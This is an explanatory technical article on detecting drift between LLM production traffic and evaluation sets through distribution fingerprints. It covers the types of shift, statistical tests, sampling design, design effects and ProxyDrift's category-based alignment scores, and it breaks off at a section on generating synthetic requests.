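# Detecting drift between production traffic and evaluation data with distribution fingerprints

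## What production traffic, evaluation data and drift are

A distribution fingerprint is a compact statistical summary of requests to an AI system. Engineers compare the fingerprint of current user requests with that of the data they tested the system on. If the two differ, the test results may no longer describe the system in use. The idea comes from older statistical research on "dataset shift", much of which concerned classifiers for images and medical data. More recently, people have applied it to chatbots and writing assistants, whose inputs are free text.

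*Production traffic* is the stream of requests that real users and programs send to a deployed system. A request is everything the model receives, including the user's words, earlier turns of the conversation, attached files and developer instructions that the user doesn't see. An *evaluation set* is a fixed collection of inputs with a way to score the system's output on each, such as a stored correct answer, a human judge or a second model. The score predicts how well the system will do in use only to the extent that the inputs resemble production traffic.

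Developers often don't know whether their evaluation data match production traffic. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) describe an office suite with hundreds of millions of users, whose requests Microsoft's engineers are not allowed to read for privacy reasons. They argue that an evaluation set with too much of one kind of task makes the overall score too high or too low, and that developers then tune the product for a mix of tasks that differs from what users actually do.

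### An example with three types of request

Suppose that a company runs an office assistant and sorts every request into one of three types. The figures are hypothetical.

| Request type | Share of evaluation set | Share of production traffic | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Document drafting | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Spreadsheet work | 20% | 30% | 60% |

The success rate for each type is the same in both places. A spreadsheet request has a 60% chance of a good result whether it comes from the evaluation set or from a user. The overall score is the average of the three rates, weighted by the shares:

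- evaluation: 0.50 × 90 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.20 × 60 = 81%
- production: 0.40 × 90 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.30 × 60 = 78%

So the company reports 81% success and its users get 78%, although the assistant is no worse at any single task. A tenth of the traffic has moved from a type of task with 90% success to one with 60%, which lowers the overall rate by a tenth of 30 points, or 3 points.

Each column of shares is a *distribution*, a list of what can turn up and how often. The company usually can't examine all of its traffic, so it works from a *sample*, say 200 of last week's requests. The shares in a sample vary by chance. If spreadsheet work makes up 30% of traffic, a random 200 requests will usually include between 47 and 73 for spreadsheet work, and only occasionally exactly 60. The *fingerprint* is whatever summary the company keeps of the sample, here three percentages. *Drift* is a difference between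 the distribution of the evaluation data and that of current production traffic, or a change in the traffic over time.

### Three kinds of change

Statisticians classify shifts by which probability distributions change and which stay the same. Here, x is an input, y is its correct answer, p denotes probabilities in the evaluation set, and q denotes probabilities in production. For example, p(y|x) is the probability in the evaluation set that y is the correct answer given the input x.

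*Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of inputs (statisticians call input variables "covariates") while each input keeps its correct answer: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). The office assistant's extra spreadsheet work is an example. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, looked for such shifts in WildChat, a public dataset of about one million consented chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a measure of the overlap between two bodies of text on which a lower score means a bigger difference. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different regions, so these prompts differed more by region than over time, even though they were all in English. Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on prompts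 from one setting and compared them with models trained on prompts from the setting under test. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This result concerns training data, not evaluation sets, but it suggests that the differences between prompts affect model performance.

*Label shift* is a change in how often each correct answer occurs, while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x|y) = p(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard illustration. A hospital trains a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease, and in January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it. Label shift could also occur when users ask the office assistant whether a spreadsheet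 formula contains an error. If a large group of beginners joins, "yes" becomes the right answer more often, even though beginners make the same kinds of mistakes as other users.

More faulty formulas among the answers means more among the inputs, so a label shift normally changes the mix of inputs too, and people confuse it with covariate shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) cites a paper that calls its problem covariate shift, though Moreo thinks label shift describes it better. The difference matters for a model that predicts pneumonia only from whether a patient has a cough. Under covariate shift, a rise in coughing does not change the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia. In a pneumonia outbreak, which is a label shift, that probability rises, and a model that still uses the old probability will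 miss cases. Open-ended work such as drafting a letter has no short list of correct answers whose shares could change, so label shift mostly concerns the parts of a system that classify things or answer yes or no.

*Concept drift*, or concept shift, is a change in what counts as a correct answer to the same input: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023. One question asks which country has the most people, and the stored answer is China, but the right answer is now India. Jiang, Chang and colleagues selected the questions whose answers change with time from five popular factual benchmarks and searched the web for current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to those questions were out of date. The share of each whole benchmark is smaller, and some of the measured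 ageing is error because the search procedure was right only about 90% of the time. Outdated answers cause models with current knowledge to lose marks. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong on 17 to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

### What a comparison of inputs can reveal

A company can nearly always collect the inputs of production requests, but correct answers are much harder to get because someone has to work them out. It therefore matters which of these changes can be detected from the inputs alone.

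Covariate shift changes the fingerprint by definition, provided that the fingerprint records the feature that changed. Label shift changes it indirectly, and Lipton and colleagues show how to recover the size of the shift. Suppose a rough classifier flags 90% of faulty formulas and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In the evaluation set, 20% of the formulas are faulty, so the classifier flags 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26% of them. In production it flags 42%. The true share s of faulty formulas then satisfies 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.42, which gives s = 40% without anyone checking a production formula. The classifier doesn't have to be good, but it must flag faulty and sound formulas at different rates. The calculation also depends on the assumption that faulty formulas still look the way they did. Lipton and colleagues call the task impossible without some assumption about what has stayed fixed.

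In pure concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. When India overtook China in population, for example, the answer to "Which country has the most people?" changed but the wording of the question did not. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) state in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that no statistic computed from inputs can identify such a change. Real events often change the inputs too. An election changes the answer to a question and also leads more people to ask it, so a shift in inputs may be a useful hint that some stored answers need checking, but the absence of a shift is no evidence that they are still right.

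Production traffic may also contain kinds of requests that the evaluation set lacks. It makes little sense to ask whether the correct answers to those requests have changed, since the evaluation set has no answers to compare them with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that the usual definition of concept shift no longer works when the two datasets do not cover the same inputs.

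### Telling drift from chance

In the office assistant example, the company draws 200 items from the evaluation set and 200 requests from production. It finds 40 spreadsheet tasks in the evaluation sample and 60 in the production sample. The difference could be drift or ordinary sampling variation.

A *two-sample test* calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. One way to do this is to pool all 400 requests, deal them at random into two piles of 200, measure the gap between the piles, and repeat this thousands of times. The gap is measured here with the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences between the observed counts and the counts expected without drift, each divided by the expected count. If the samples match the table exactly, with 100, 60 and 40 requests of the three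 types on the evaluation side and 80, 60 and 60 on the production side, about 4.5% of random deals give a gap at least as large. That percentage is the test's *p-value*. If the company decided beforehand to raise an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 5%, it raises one now.

A *false alarm* is an alarm when nothing has changed. At the 5% threshold, about one test in twenty raises a false alarm when there is no drift, so a company that runs a separate test every week should expect two or three a year. A *missed change* is a real change that raises no alarm. Even if the true production shares are those in the table, a sample might by chance contain only 50 spreadsheet requests, and the test would raise no alarm. *Statistical power* is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. For the change in the example, at the 5% threshold, it is about 33% with 100 requests on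 each side, 60% with 200 and 90% with 400. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed changes, unless the company also collects more data.

More data will not help if the fingerprint doesn't measure what changed. If users moved from simple sums to financial models spread over a dozen sheets, spreadsheet work would still be 30% of traffic and the three percentages would not change. In *Failing Loudly*, a study of shift detection on images, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) acknowledge that any summary that gives many different inputs the same value has this weakness. They guess that such hidden shifts are very rare unless someone creates them deliberately. That may be fair for the image summaries in their experiments, several of which had 32 numbers, but it is a less safe assumption for a fingerprint with only three coarse categories.

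### Traffic fingerprints and model fingerprints

A traffic fingerprint summarises what users send, but "fingerprint" can also refer to a *model fingerprint*, which summarises a model's answers to the same prompts sent repeatedly. A change in a model fingerprint suggests that the model, or the infrastructure running it, has changed.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stability Monitor, which works in this way. It sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint (the address at which a provider offers a model), several times each, for 800 short requests in all. It turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For each prompt it then measures how far the new answers lie from the old ones, allowing for the spread within each batch, and adds up the results. A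 shuffling test like the one above gives a p-value. The system accumulates this evidence from one fingerprint to the next. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and takes the latest fingerprint as its new baseline. In trials on a locally run model, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed copy of the model at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

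Such changes also happen on commercial services. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used a different method to watch 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. In one case the provider had redirected requests to an entirely different model, as its changelog confirmed.

A model fingerprint shows that answers differ, but not whether they are worse. It contains no information about users, while a traffic fingerprint contains none about the model, so an engineer may need both when quality falls. If the office assistant's success rate in production were 74% instead of 78%, the change in the mix of requests would explain three of the seven missing points. The other four would need a different cause, perhaps harder requests within a type or a changed model.

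Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints about the company's Claude models to three faults in its serving infrastructure. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the degradation that users were reporting. A traffic fingerprint would not have detected it either, because the problem did not come from the traffic. A model fingerprint might have, although in early August the routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests, or about six in a random sample of 800.

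Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems from March and April 2026 that were harder to locate. They affected Claude Code, a programming tool, and two related products, but not the API that outside developers use to reach the models. A model fingerprint taken through the API would therefore have shown no change. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, one fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from it. Another change added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. Both altered the model's input without any change in what users typed. A traffic fingerprint built only from users' words would have missed them, but one built from the whole request, including its context, might have caught them.

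## Drawing a sample that stands for production traffic

To compare an evaluation set with production traffic, a company first needs a *reference sample*, a set of production requests that serves as the standard. It has to decide what counts as one record, which product and weeks to cover, whom to leave out, and how to sample from the rest. Each decision alters the shares in the fingerprint. If two engineers carefully sample the same log, one by message and one by user, their fingerprints can differ widely even though the traffic hasn't drifted.

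### Turns, conversations, users and agent tasks

Suppose that on one day 90 users of the office assistant send 2 short questions each, while 10 users send 40 spreadsheet requests each. Spreadsheet work is then 69% of requests (400 of 580), but only 10% of users do any. Sampling by *turn* (one user message) estimates the 69%, which is the figure to use for predicting the success rate over all requests. Sampling by user estimates the 10%, which is more useful for finding out how many customers the assistant serves well.

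OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both kinds of figure for three rare types of conversation:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figures are three to seven times as high, partly because one matching message in a week is enough to count a user. (In the second row the definitions also differ a little: the user figure covers only explicit signs, the message figure implicit ones too.)

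Counting by request and counting by user can also lead to different conclusions about whether traffic has changed. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed a log of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models on request, between April 2025 and April 2026. The typical input length per request stayed broadly stable all year, but when counted by user, people who joined later typically sent longer inputs than those who had joined earlier. A fingerprint of input length by request would have shown little drift and missed this difference.

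A conversation is a sampling unit larger than a turn and smaller than a user. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations uniformly for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), then drew one message from each. With this method, a message in a 50-message conversation is one-fiftieth as likely to be chosen as a message that is a whole conversation by itself, so long conversations count for less than their share of the traffic unless the analyst weights them up. For a subset of about 130,000 users, they drew two more samples, one in which users count in proportion to the messages they send and one with at most six messages per user.

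The choice of sampling unit matters more for agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a code runner. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of coding agents into sessions, requests and steps. A session contains one or more user requests, and the agent works through each request in steps. A step is one call to the model plus any tools it triggers. In 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, the median session had 15 steps that followed a tool's output rather than a user's message, and the session at the 99th percentile had 1,107. A uniform draw of these steps would pick from the longer session about 70 times as often.

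Sometimes the log determines the sampling unit. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from its API because it had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, which is a share of activity, not of customers or tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the method overrepresents work with many consecutive calls, such as repeated file edits.

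Whatever the unit, a record needs its context. Chatterji and colleagues included up to ten preceding messages because a message like "10 more" can't be classified without the earlier one, which in their example asked for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. Recording who wrote each turn also helps, because in agent logs the surrounding software sends reminders and scheduled prompts under the same "user" label as a person's messages. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that people wrote 74.8% of the input turns in its sessions from Claude Code and only 30.8% in those from another agent, OpenClaw. Turns written by people and by software are both production traffic, but an engineer who wants to know what people ask for has to separate them.

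### Product and time window

Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample. Technical help as a whole fell from 12% to about 5% of messages in a year, possibly because programmers had moved to the API and to dedicated coding tools. A company that sampled only its chat product would have seen programming decline while it grew elsewhere. The reference sample should therefore come from the product that the evaluation set is meant to represent. Outside researchers rarely have that product's logs, so they may have to use a public substitute such as WildChat.

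Choosing a time window involves a compromise. Traffic on Chutes is heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC), so a sample from a few hours on a Tuesday overrepresents whoever is at work then. Sampling whole weeks avoids this. Longer windows also provide more records and smooth out odd events, but they mix old habits with new ones. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to 24% between July 2024 and July 2025, so a sample pooled over that year would not match usage at either end. Usage can also change within months. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of traffic in November to 19% in February. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a long window of ChatGPT traffic and later thought that the most recent data might have been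 better.

Drawing about the same number of records each day covers a time window evenly and stops a single busy day from dominating the sample. *Trace2Eval* (2026) sampled 20,000 records of coding-agent work from June and July 2026 this way. Because this gives a request on a quiet Sunday a better chance of selection than one on a busy Wednesday, anyone estimating shares of the whole traffic must weight each day by its volume.

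### Exclusions and the bias they cause

Companies leave out some traffic for legal and ethical reasons. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of sharing messages for model training, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and anyone not logged in. Researchers exclude other traffic to suit their research question. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), Daepp and Slaughter studied repeat users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, so they dropped everyone with fewer than five conversations. A drift check with the same rule would miss most newcomers.

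Let e be the excluded share of traffic, a the share of some request type in the remaining traffic, and b its share in the excluded traffic. The true share is (1 − e)a + eb, so the exclusion causes an error of e(a − b). If a quarter of the office assistant's traffic is off limits, and spreadsheet work makes up 30% of the rest but 50% of the excluded part, the true share is 35% and the sample will show about 30%. A larger sample would estimate the 30% more precisely but wouldn't correct the error. If the company knows nothing about the excluded quarter, it can conclude only that the true share lies between 22.5% and 47.5%.

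Opt-outs are a likely source of such differences, since people with confidential work have more reason to opt out. The company can often still count the excluded requests. Chatterji and colleagues had exact daily message totals for all consumer plans and weighted their sample to match them. Such weighting corrects for days with too few or too many records, but not for differences in content between people who share their data and people who don't. A steady exclusion does less harm when a company compares one week with the next, because similar errors partly cancel. But if a change in privacy settings makes the opt-out rate jump, the sample will shift even if nobody has changed what they ask.

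Storage limits restrict how far back a company can sample its traffic. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) notes that model providers' API terms typically allow them to keep data for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. An engineer who depends on such a log can't draw last quarter's sample today, and has to compute the fingerprint before the text is deleted. Older samples may also be less complete than recent ones, because users have had more time to delete their data.

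*De-identification*, the removal of details that could reveal who a person is, changes the records that are kept. Zhu and colleagues released only character counts, token counts, times and pseudonyms, which are enough to fingerprint lengths but not topics. Chatterji and colleagues ran messages through a filter for personal information and cut each one at 5,000 characters before a model classified it. If the evaluation set has not gone through the same steps, the gaps left by the filter and the missing ends of long messages may look like drift. Anthropic also set a minimum group size, dropping clusters of tool calls that came from too few customers. This protects those customers but removes new and unusual uses, which an old evaluation set is most likely to lack.

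### Uniform, stratified and capped draws

In a *uniform* draw, every eligible record has the same chance of being selected, so each type of record's share of the sample directly estimates its share of the eligible traffic. A *stratified* draw splits the traffic into groups and takes a chosen number of records from each, usually to get enough from small groups. A *capped* draw limits how many records any one account can supply.

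Daepp and Slaughter combined the last two. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, which gave them 686,722 conversations from 54,841 users in 227 countries. This design is good for comparing countries, but an unweighted average over the whole sample would describe Copilot's traffic poorly, because a small country contributes about as many users as a huge one.

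To estimate the makeup of the traffic from the sample, the analyst gives each record a *sampling weight*, the reciprocal of its chance of selection. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a sample of 999 conversation segments from a population of 18,383, with equal numbers from three strata. One stratum made up 3.6% of the population but a third of the sample, so each of its sampled segments stands for about two in the population, while each of the others stands for about 27 on average. Without the weights, the rare stratum would appear about nine times as common as it is.

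A simpler arrangement is to keep a uniform sample for measuring proportions and a separate sample for studying rare cases. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand people from long-running conversations, has 1,227 user messages sampled without regard to whether they need memory of earlier messages, and another 373 found by searching for messages that do. It uses only the first group to estimate rates for the traffic. A rate calculated from both groups together would not describe either the traffic or the messages found by search.

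### Why records from one account are not independent

Records from the same account can be much alike. An accountant may ask about spreadsheets every day, and a script may send the same instruction thousands of times with a different document attached. The tenth record from such an account adds little to the first nine. Statisticians measure this likeness with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), which is the correlation between two records from the same account on whatever the fingerprint counts. It is 0 when records from the same account are no more alike than records from different accounts, and 1 when all the records from an account are the same in that respect.

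Take m records from each account, each with variance σ². If the records were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ². The correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, for a total of mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent, equally weighted records that would carry as much information. With 20 records from each of 500 accounts and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 1,500. The margin of error on a share of 30% is then 2.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. Leslie Kish proposed the formula on intuitive grounds for survey research. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) derived it from a statistical model in *A model based justification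 of Kish's formula for design effects* and concluded that it tends to overstate the design effect.

Collecting more from the same 500 accounts soon stops helping:

| Records per account | Total records | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2.2 | 1,136 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 6.7 | 1,493 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 30.7 | 1,629 |

With 500 accounts and ρ = 0.3, the effective size can never exceed 500/0.3, or about 1,667, however many records the company collects. At ρ = 1, it falls to the number of clusters, here 500, as PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* explains. One record from each of 10,000 accounts would have an effective size of 10,000. Some real samples come close to one record per account. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, or 1.7 sessions each. If those sessions were evenly spread across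 people, the design effect at ρ = 0.3 would be only about 1.2.

The correction is unnecessary if an engineer draws requests uniformly from last week's complete log and only wants to know last week's shares. Drift detection needs the correction because it compares one period with another, and between periods some accounts arrive, leave, or send far more requests than before. With a design effect of 6.7 in two samples from different accounts, an uncorrected test of a single share at the 5% threshold would raise a false alarm about 45% of the time.

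### How concentrated traffic can be

Accounts can differ greatly in how many requests they send, so the convenient assumption of equal numbers per account can be badly wrong. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, examined three one-hour windows of the Chutes log, with between 643,220 and 881,167 requests each. In each window, between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts sent at least ten requests, but the ten largest sent 77% to 87% of the traffic. The largest account sent up to 410,049 requests in an hour.

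When accounts differ in size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared record counts divided by the total number of records. Suppose ten accounts supply 80% of a uniform sample of 10,000, with 800 records each, and the remaining 2,000 records each come from a different account. Then m is about 640, and at ρ = 0.3 the design effect is about 193, so the sample is equivalent to roughly 52 independent records. An uneven split among the ten accounts would reduce that number further.

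Chutes is an open platform where a large "user" may be an application or a relay serving many people, so a consumer chatbot's traffic may be much less concentrated among a few users. But *ServeGen* (2025) also describes a workload in which 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. The largest clients were fairly stable except in how many requests they sent, and the workload changed mainly when their rates did. In traffic like this, a drift alarm may mean only that one customer has started a large job.

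Capping the number of records per account keeps one large customer from filling the sample, but it shifts the estimate from requests towards users. Weighting can restore the shares by request, but then a few records from the biggest accounts carry most of the weight and precision falls again. Keeping both the capped and uncapped samples and checking whether they agree is usually more informative. A cap works only if different accounts belong to different customers. Nixon and colleagues saw groups of accounts become active together and suggest that one operator may spread its traffic over several accounts to stay within the platform's limits.

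### How many records it takes to find a rare request

If a type of request has frequency p, a sample of n independent records contains none of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. OpenAI estimates that 1 in 10,000 messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a sample of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of them.

If a type of record makes up a small fraction p of traffic, the probability that a sample of n records contains none of that type is close to e^(−np). Setting this to 5% gives np = 3.0, so **about 3/p records give a 95% chance of seeing at least one**. A type that occurs once in 10,000 records therefore needs a sample of 30,000. If a type is absent from n records, its frequency is probably below 3/n. An engineer who finds no legal questions among 1,000 requests can't rule out that they make up 0.2% of the traffic.

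Estimating a rare type's frequency to within about 20% either way takes around 100 examples rather than one, which means a million records if the type makes up 1 in 10,000. The rule also assumes that the records are independent. Suppose the rare type comes from only 1 account in 10,000, which sends nothing else. A sample of 20 records from each of 1,500 accounts contains 30,000 records but has only 1,500 chances of including such an account, so it will miss the type 86% of the time.

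A uniform draw is likely to miss very rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a failure which occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test on 1 million. They propose a stratified draw that favours risky cases, with a correction afterwards. This requires a way to find the risky cases. If 1 in 10,000 messages is risky, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary messages would produce about ten false hits for every true one, so a person or another system has to check the hits before they are counted.

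### What a sampling record should state

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) gives a short but useful record of its sampling. The source was 59,316 sales conversations from March to July 2025, of which 319 led to a verified sale. The researchers randomly drew 25 successful conversations (seed 42) from 170 eligible ones with at least five user messages. They also drew 35 unsuccessful conversations with at least eight user messages, spread across sales agents. A reader can calculate from these figures that successful conversations make up 42% of the sample but 0.5% of the source.

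For production traffic, the record should state:

- the product, the model version, and the start and end of the window with the time zone
- the log that the records came from, its size, and whether it was already a sample (Chatterji and colleagues drew from a table whose own sampling rate had varied over time)
- the unit, how much context each record includes, and whether machine-written turns count
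- every exclusion in the order applied, with the number of records left after each
- the type of draw, any strata and caps, the random seed and the version of the sampling code
- each record's stratum, sampling weight and pseudonymous account, without which nobody can calculate the design effect
- the method of de-identification, any shortening of the text, and the date by which the source must be deleted.

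Each record should keep the stratum label that the sampler used, even if a later check shows that the record belonged in another stratum. *RealCompanion* preserves this label for every message, so that readers can audit the selection as well as the answers. Such details also help to expose a sample that did not come from its stated source. A seed reproduces the same records only while the log exists. After the log is deleted, an engineer can still apply the same rules to a new month, as drift detection requires.

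## Summarising requests as category counts

The simplest fingerprint of a sample is a table of the share of requests in each category, such as the office assistant's three percentages. It contains none of the users' words, and anyone can see from it which category has grown. The hard parts are choosing the categories and turning many small differences into a judgement about drift. Levit and colleagues described a complete system of this kind, ProxyDrift, in August 2026. It monitors requests in Microsoft's office suite and generates new evaluation data to match them.

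### From a request to a row of labels

After each session, a language model reads the user's request inside Microsoft's compliance boundary, the part of its systems where software may process private data. The model describes the request on 17 *dimensions*, each with its own list of permitted values, and ordinary code records four more.

| Group | Number of dimensions | Examples of values |
|---|---|---|
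| Intent and style | 6 | troubleshooting, document creation; informal, formal |
| Tone | 3 | frustration, curiosity; low urgency, critical urgency |
| Output wanted | 5 | report, letter; Word, PDF; brief, extensive |
| Content | 3 | law, mathematics; abstract, highly specific |
| Recorded by code | 4 | 10–20 words; Japanese; an attached spreadsheet |

Suppose a user writes, "Make a one-page summary of the attached sales figures for my manager by noon." The labels might be document creation and summarisation, neutral formality, high urgency, report, brief, business, and one attached spreadsheet. This row of labels, which Levit and colleagues call a proxy, leaves the boundary without the user's sentence. The model gives each label a confidence score and can return "unknown". If it uses a value that isn't on the list, the software reports the error to the model, which tries again, up to ten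 times.

Every day, scheduled programs add up the rows for each product feature. They compute each value's share of its dimension and, for each of the 210 pairs of dimensions, a table of how often each combination of values occurs. Engineers get the corresponding figures for an evaluation set by running the same classifier over it.

Adding dimensions leaves fewer changes undetected. If requests shifted from simple sums to financial models, the office assistant's three percentages would not show it, but the shares for technical language or number of stated requirements would probably change.

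### Measuring the distance between two sets of shares

One measure of the gap between two sets of shares is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. For the office assistant, it is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10.

ProxyDrift uses the *Jensen–Shannon distance* instead, which compares each side with the midpoint between them. Write p for the evaluation shares, q for the production shares and m = (p + q)/2. Then

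distance = √{ [½ Σ q ln(q/m) + ½ Σ p ln(p/m)] / ln 2 }

Dividing by ln 2 makes the maximum 1. The office assistant's figures are:

| Request type | p | q | m | q ln(q/m) | p ln(p/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.0471 | 0.0527 |
| Document drafting | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreadsheet work | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0547 | −0.0446 |
| Sum | | | | 0.0076 | 0.0081 |

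The average of the two sums is 0.0078. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.0113, and the square root is about 0.106.

Levit and colleagues preferred this measure because it is especially sensitive to categories missing from one of the two datasets. The distance is 0.16 if a type of request makes up 5% of production and none of the evaluation set, but only 0.04 if it makes up 45% of one and 50% of the other. The total variation distance is 0.05 in both cases. For an evaluation set, the first gap is usually worse because no item tests the missing type.

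### Correcting for reshuffled categories

A distance of 0.106 is hard to interpret by itself, and what counts as large depends on how many categories there are and how uneven their shares are. ProxyDrift therefore compares the distance with a baseline. It keeps the production shares fixed, deals the evaluation shares out to the categories in random order, measures the distance again, and averages over 50,000 such reshuffles. The *alignment score* is

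alignment = 1 − distance / average distance over reshuffles

with any negative result set to 0. Identical shares score 1.

Three categories have only six orders, so we can work out the average by hand. Two orders leave 50% on short questions and give 0.106, two put 30% there and give 0.175, and two put 20% there and give 0.207. The average is about 0.163, so the alignment is 1 − 0.106/0.163, or about 0.35. Levit and colleagues call scores below one third bad and scores from two thirds upwards good, so the office assistant's evaluation set is just inside the middle band.

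Unlike the shuffling test for telling drift from chance, this procedure moves whole shares from one category name to another, so the number of requests doesn't affect the score. A score of 0.35 could come from 20 requests or 20 million.

The correction also gives a perfectly uniform evaluation set a score of 0, however close production is. Suppose the company rebuilds its evaluation set with exactly one third of each request type. The distance to production falls from 0.106 to 0.059, so the new set is a better match. But reshuffling three equal shares leaves them unchanged, so the average over reshuffles is also 0.059, and the alignment score drops from 0.35 to 0. The score is also 0 if only production is uniform, and if both are uniform, the formula divides zero by zero. People who build tests often balance the categories on purpose, so an engineer should look at the plain distance as well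 as the alignment score.

### Combining 21 dimensions into one score

Each dimension gets its own alignment score. ProxyDrift gives less weight to dimensions that repeat what others measure, because a simple average of the 21 scores would count some changes twice. For example, a request with more words nearly always has more characters.

The calculation uses two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* H of a dimension is the uncertainty about a request's label. It is 0 if every request has the same label and highest if all labels are equally common. The *mutual information* of two dimensions is the amount by which knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about the other, and it is 0 if they are independent.

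Experts first give each dimension an importance weight w, so that a change in what users want, for example, can count for more than a change in formality. ProxyDrift then takes the dimensions in decreasing order of w × H. For each one, it divides the mutual information with every earlier dimension by the dimension's own entropy and sums the results to get the redundancy r. It multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.8r, or by 0 if that is negative. The overall score is the weighted average of the alignment scores, using these reduced weights.

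Suppose three dimensions are equally important. Intent has an alignment of 0.9, and word count and character count have 0.4 each. The simple average is 0.57. If word count already contains 90% of the information in character count, and neither overlaps with intent, the weight of character count falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The overall score becomes (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.4)/2.28, or 0.62. The method can also discount too much. If three earlier dimensions all contain the same 45% of the information in a fourth, r is 1.35 and the fourth drops out, even though 55% of its information is new.

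The overlap between dimensions affects only the weights. The alignment scores still compare one dimension at a time, so they miss changes in how labels combine. Suppose 60% of production requests are for formal reports and 40% are for informal spreadsheets, while the evaluation set has 20% formal reports, 40% formal spreadsheets and 40% informal reports. Both datasets are 60% formal and 60% reports, so both dimensions have perfect alignment, yet only the formal reports, a fifth of the evaluation set, match requests that users send. ProxyDrift already has the pair tables that would show this mismatch, and an engineer could apply the Jensen–Shannon distance to the most important ones.

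### Generating synthetic requests with a Chow–Liu tree

Microsoft can't copy users' requests into an evaluation set, so ProxyDrift draws artificial rows of labels and has a language model write a request for each. The simplest way is to draw each label independently, matching how often its values occur in production. But if 5% of requests concern legal documents and 40% have a casual tone, independent draws make 2% of the set casual legal documents, even if no user asks for one.

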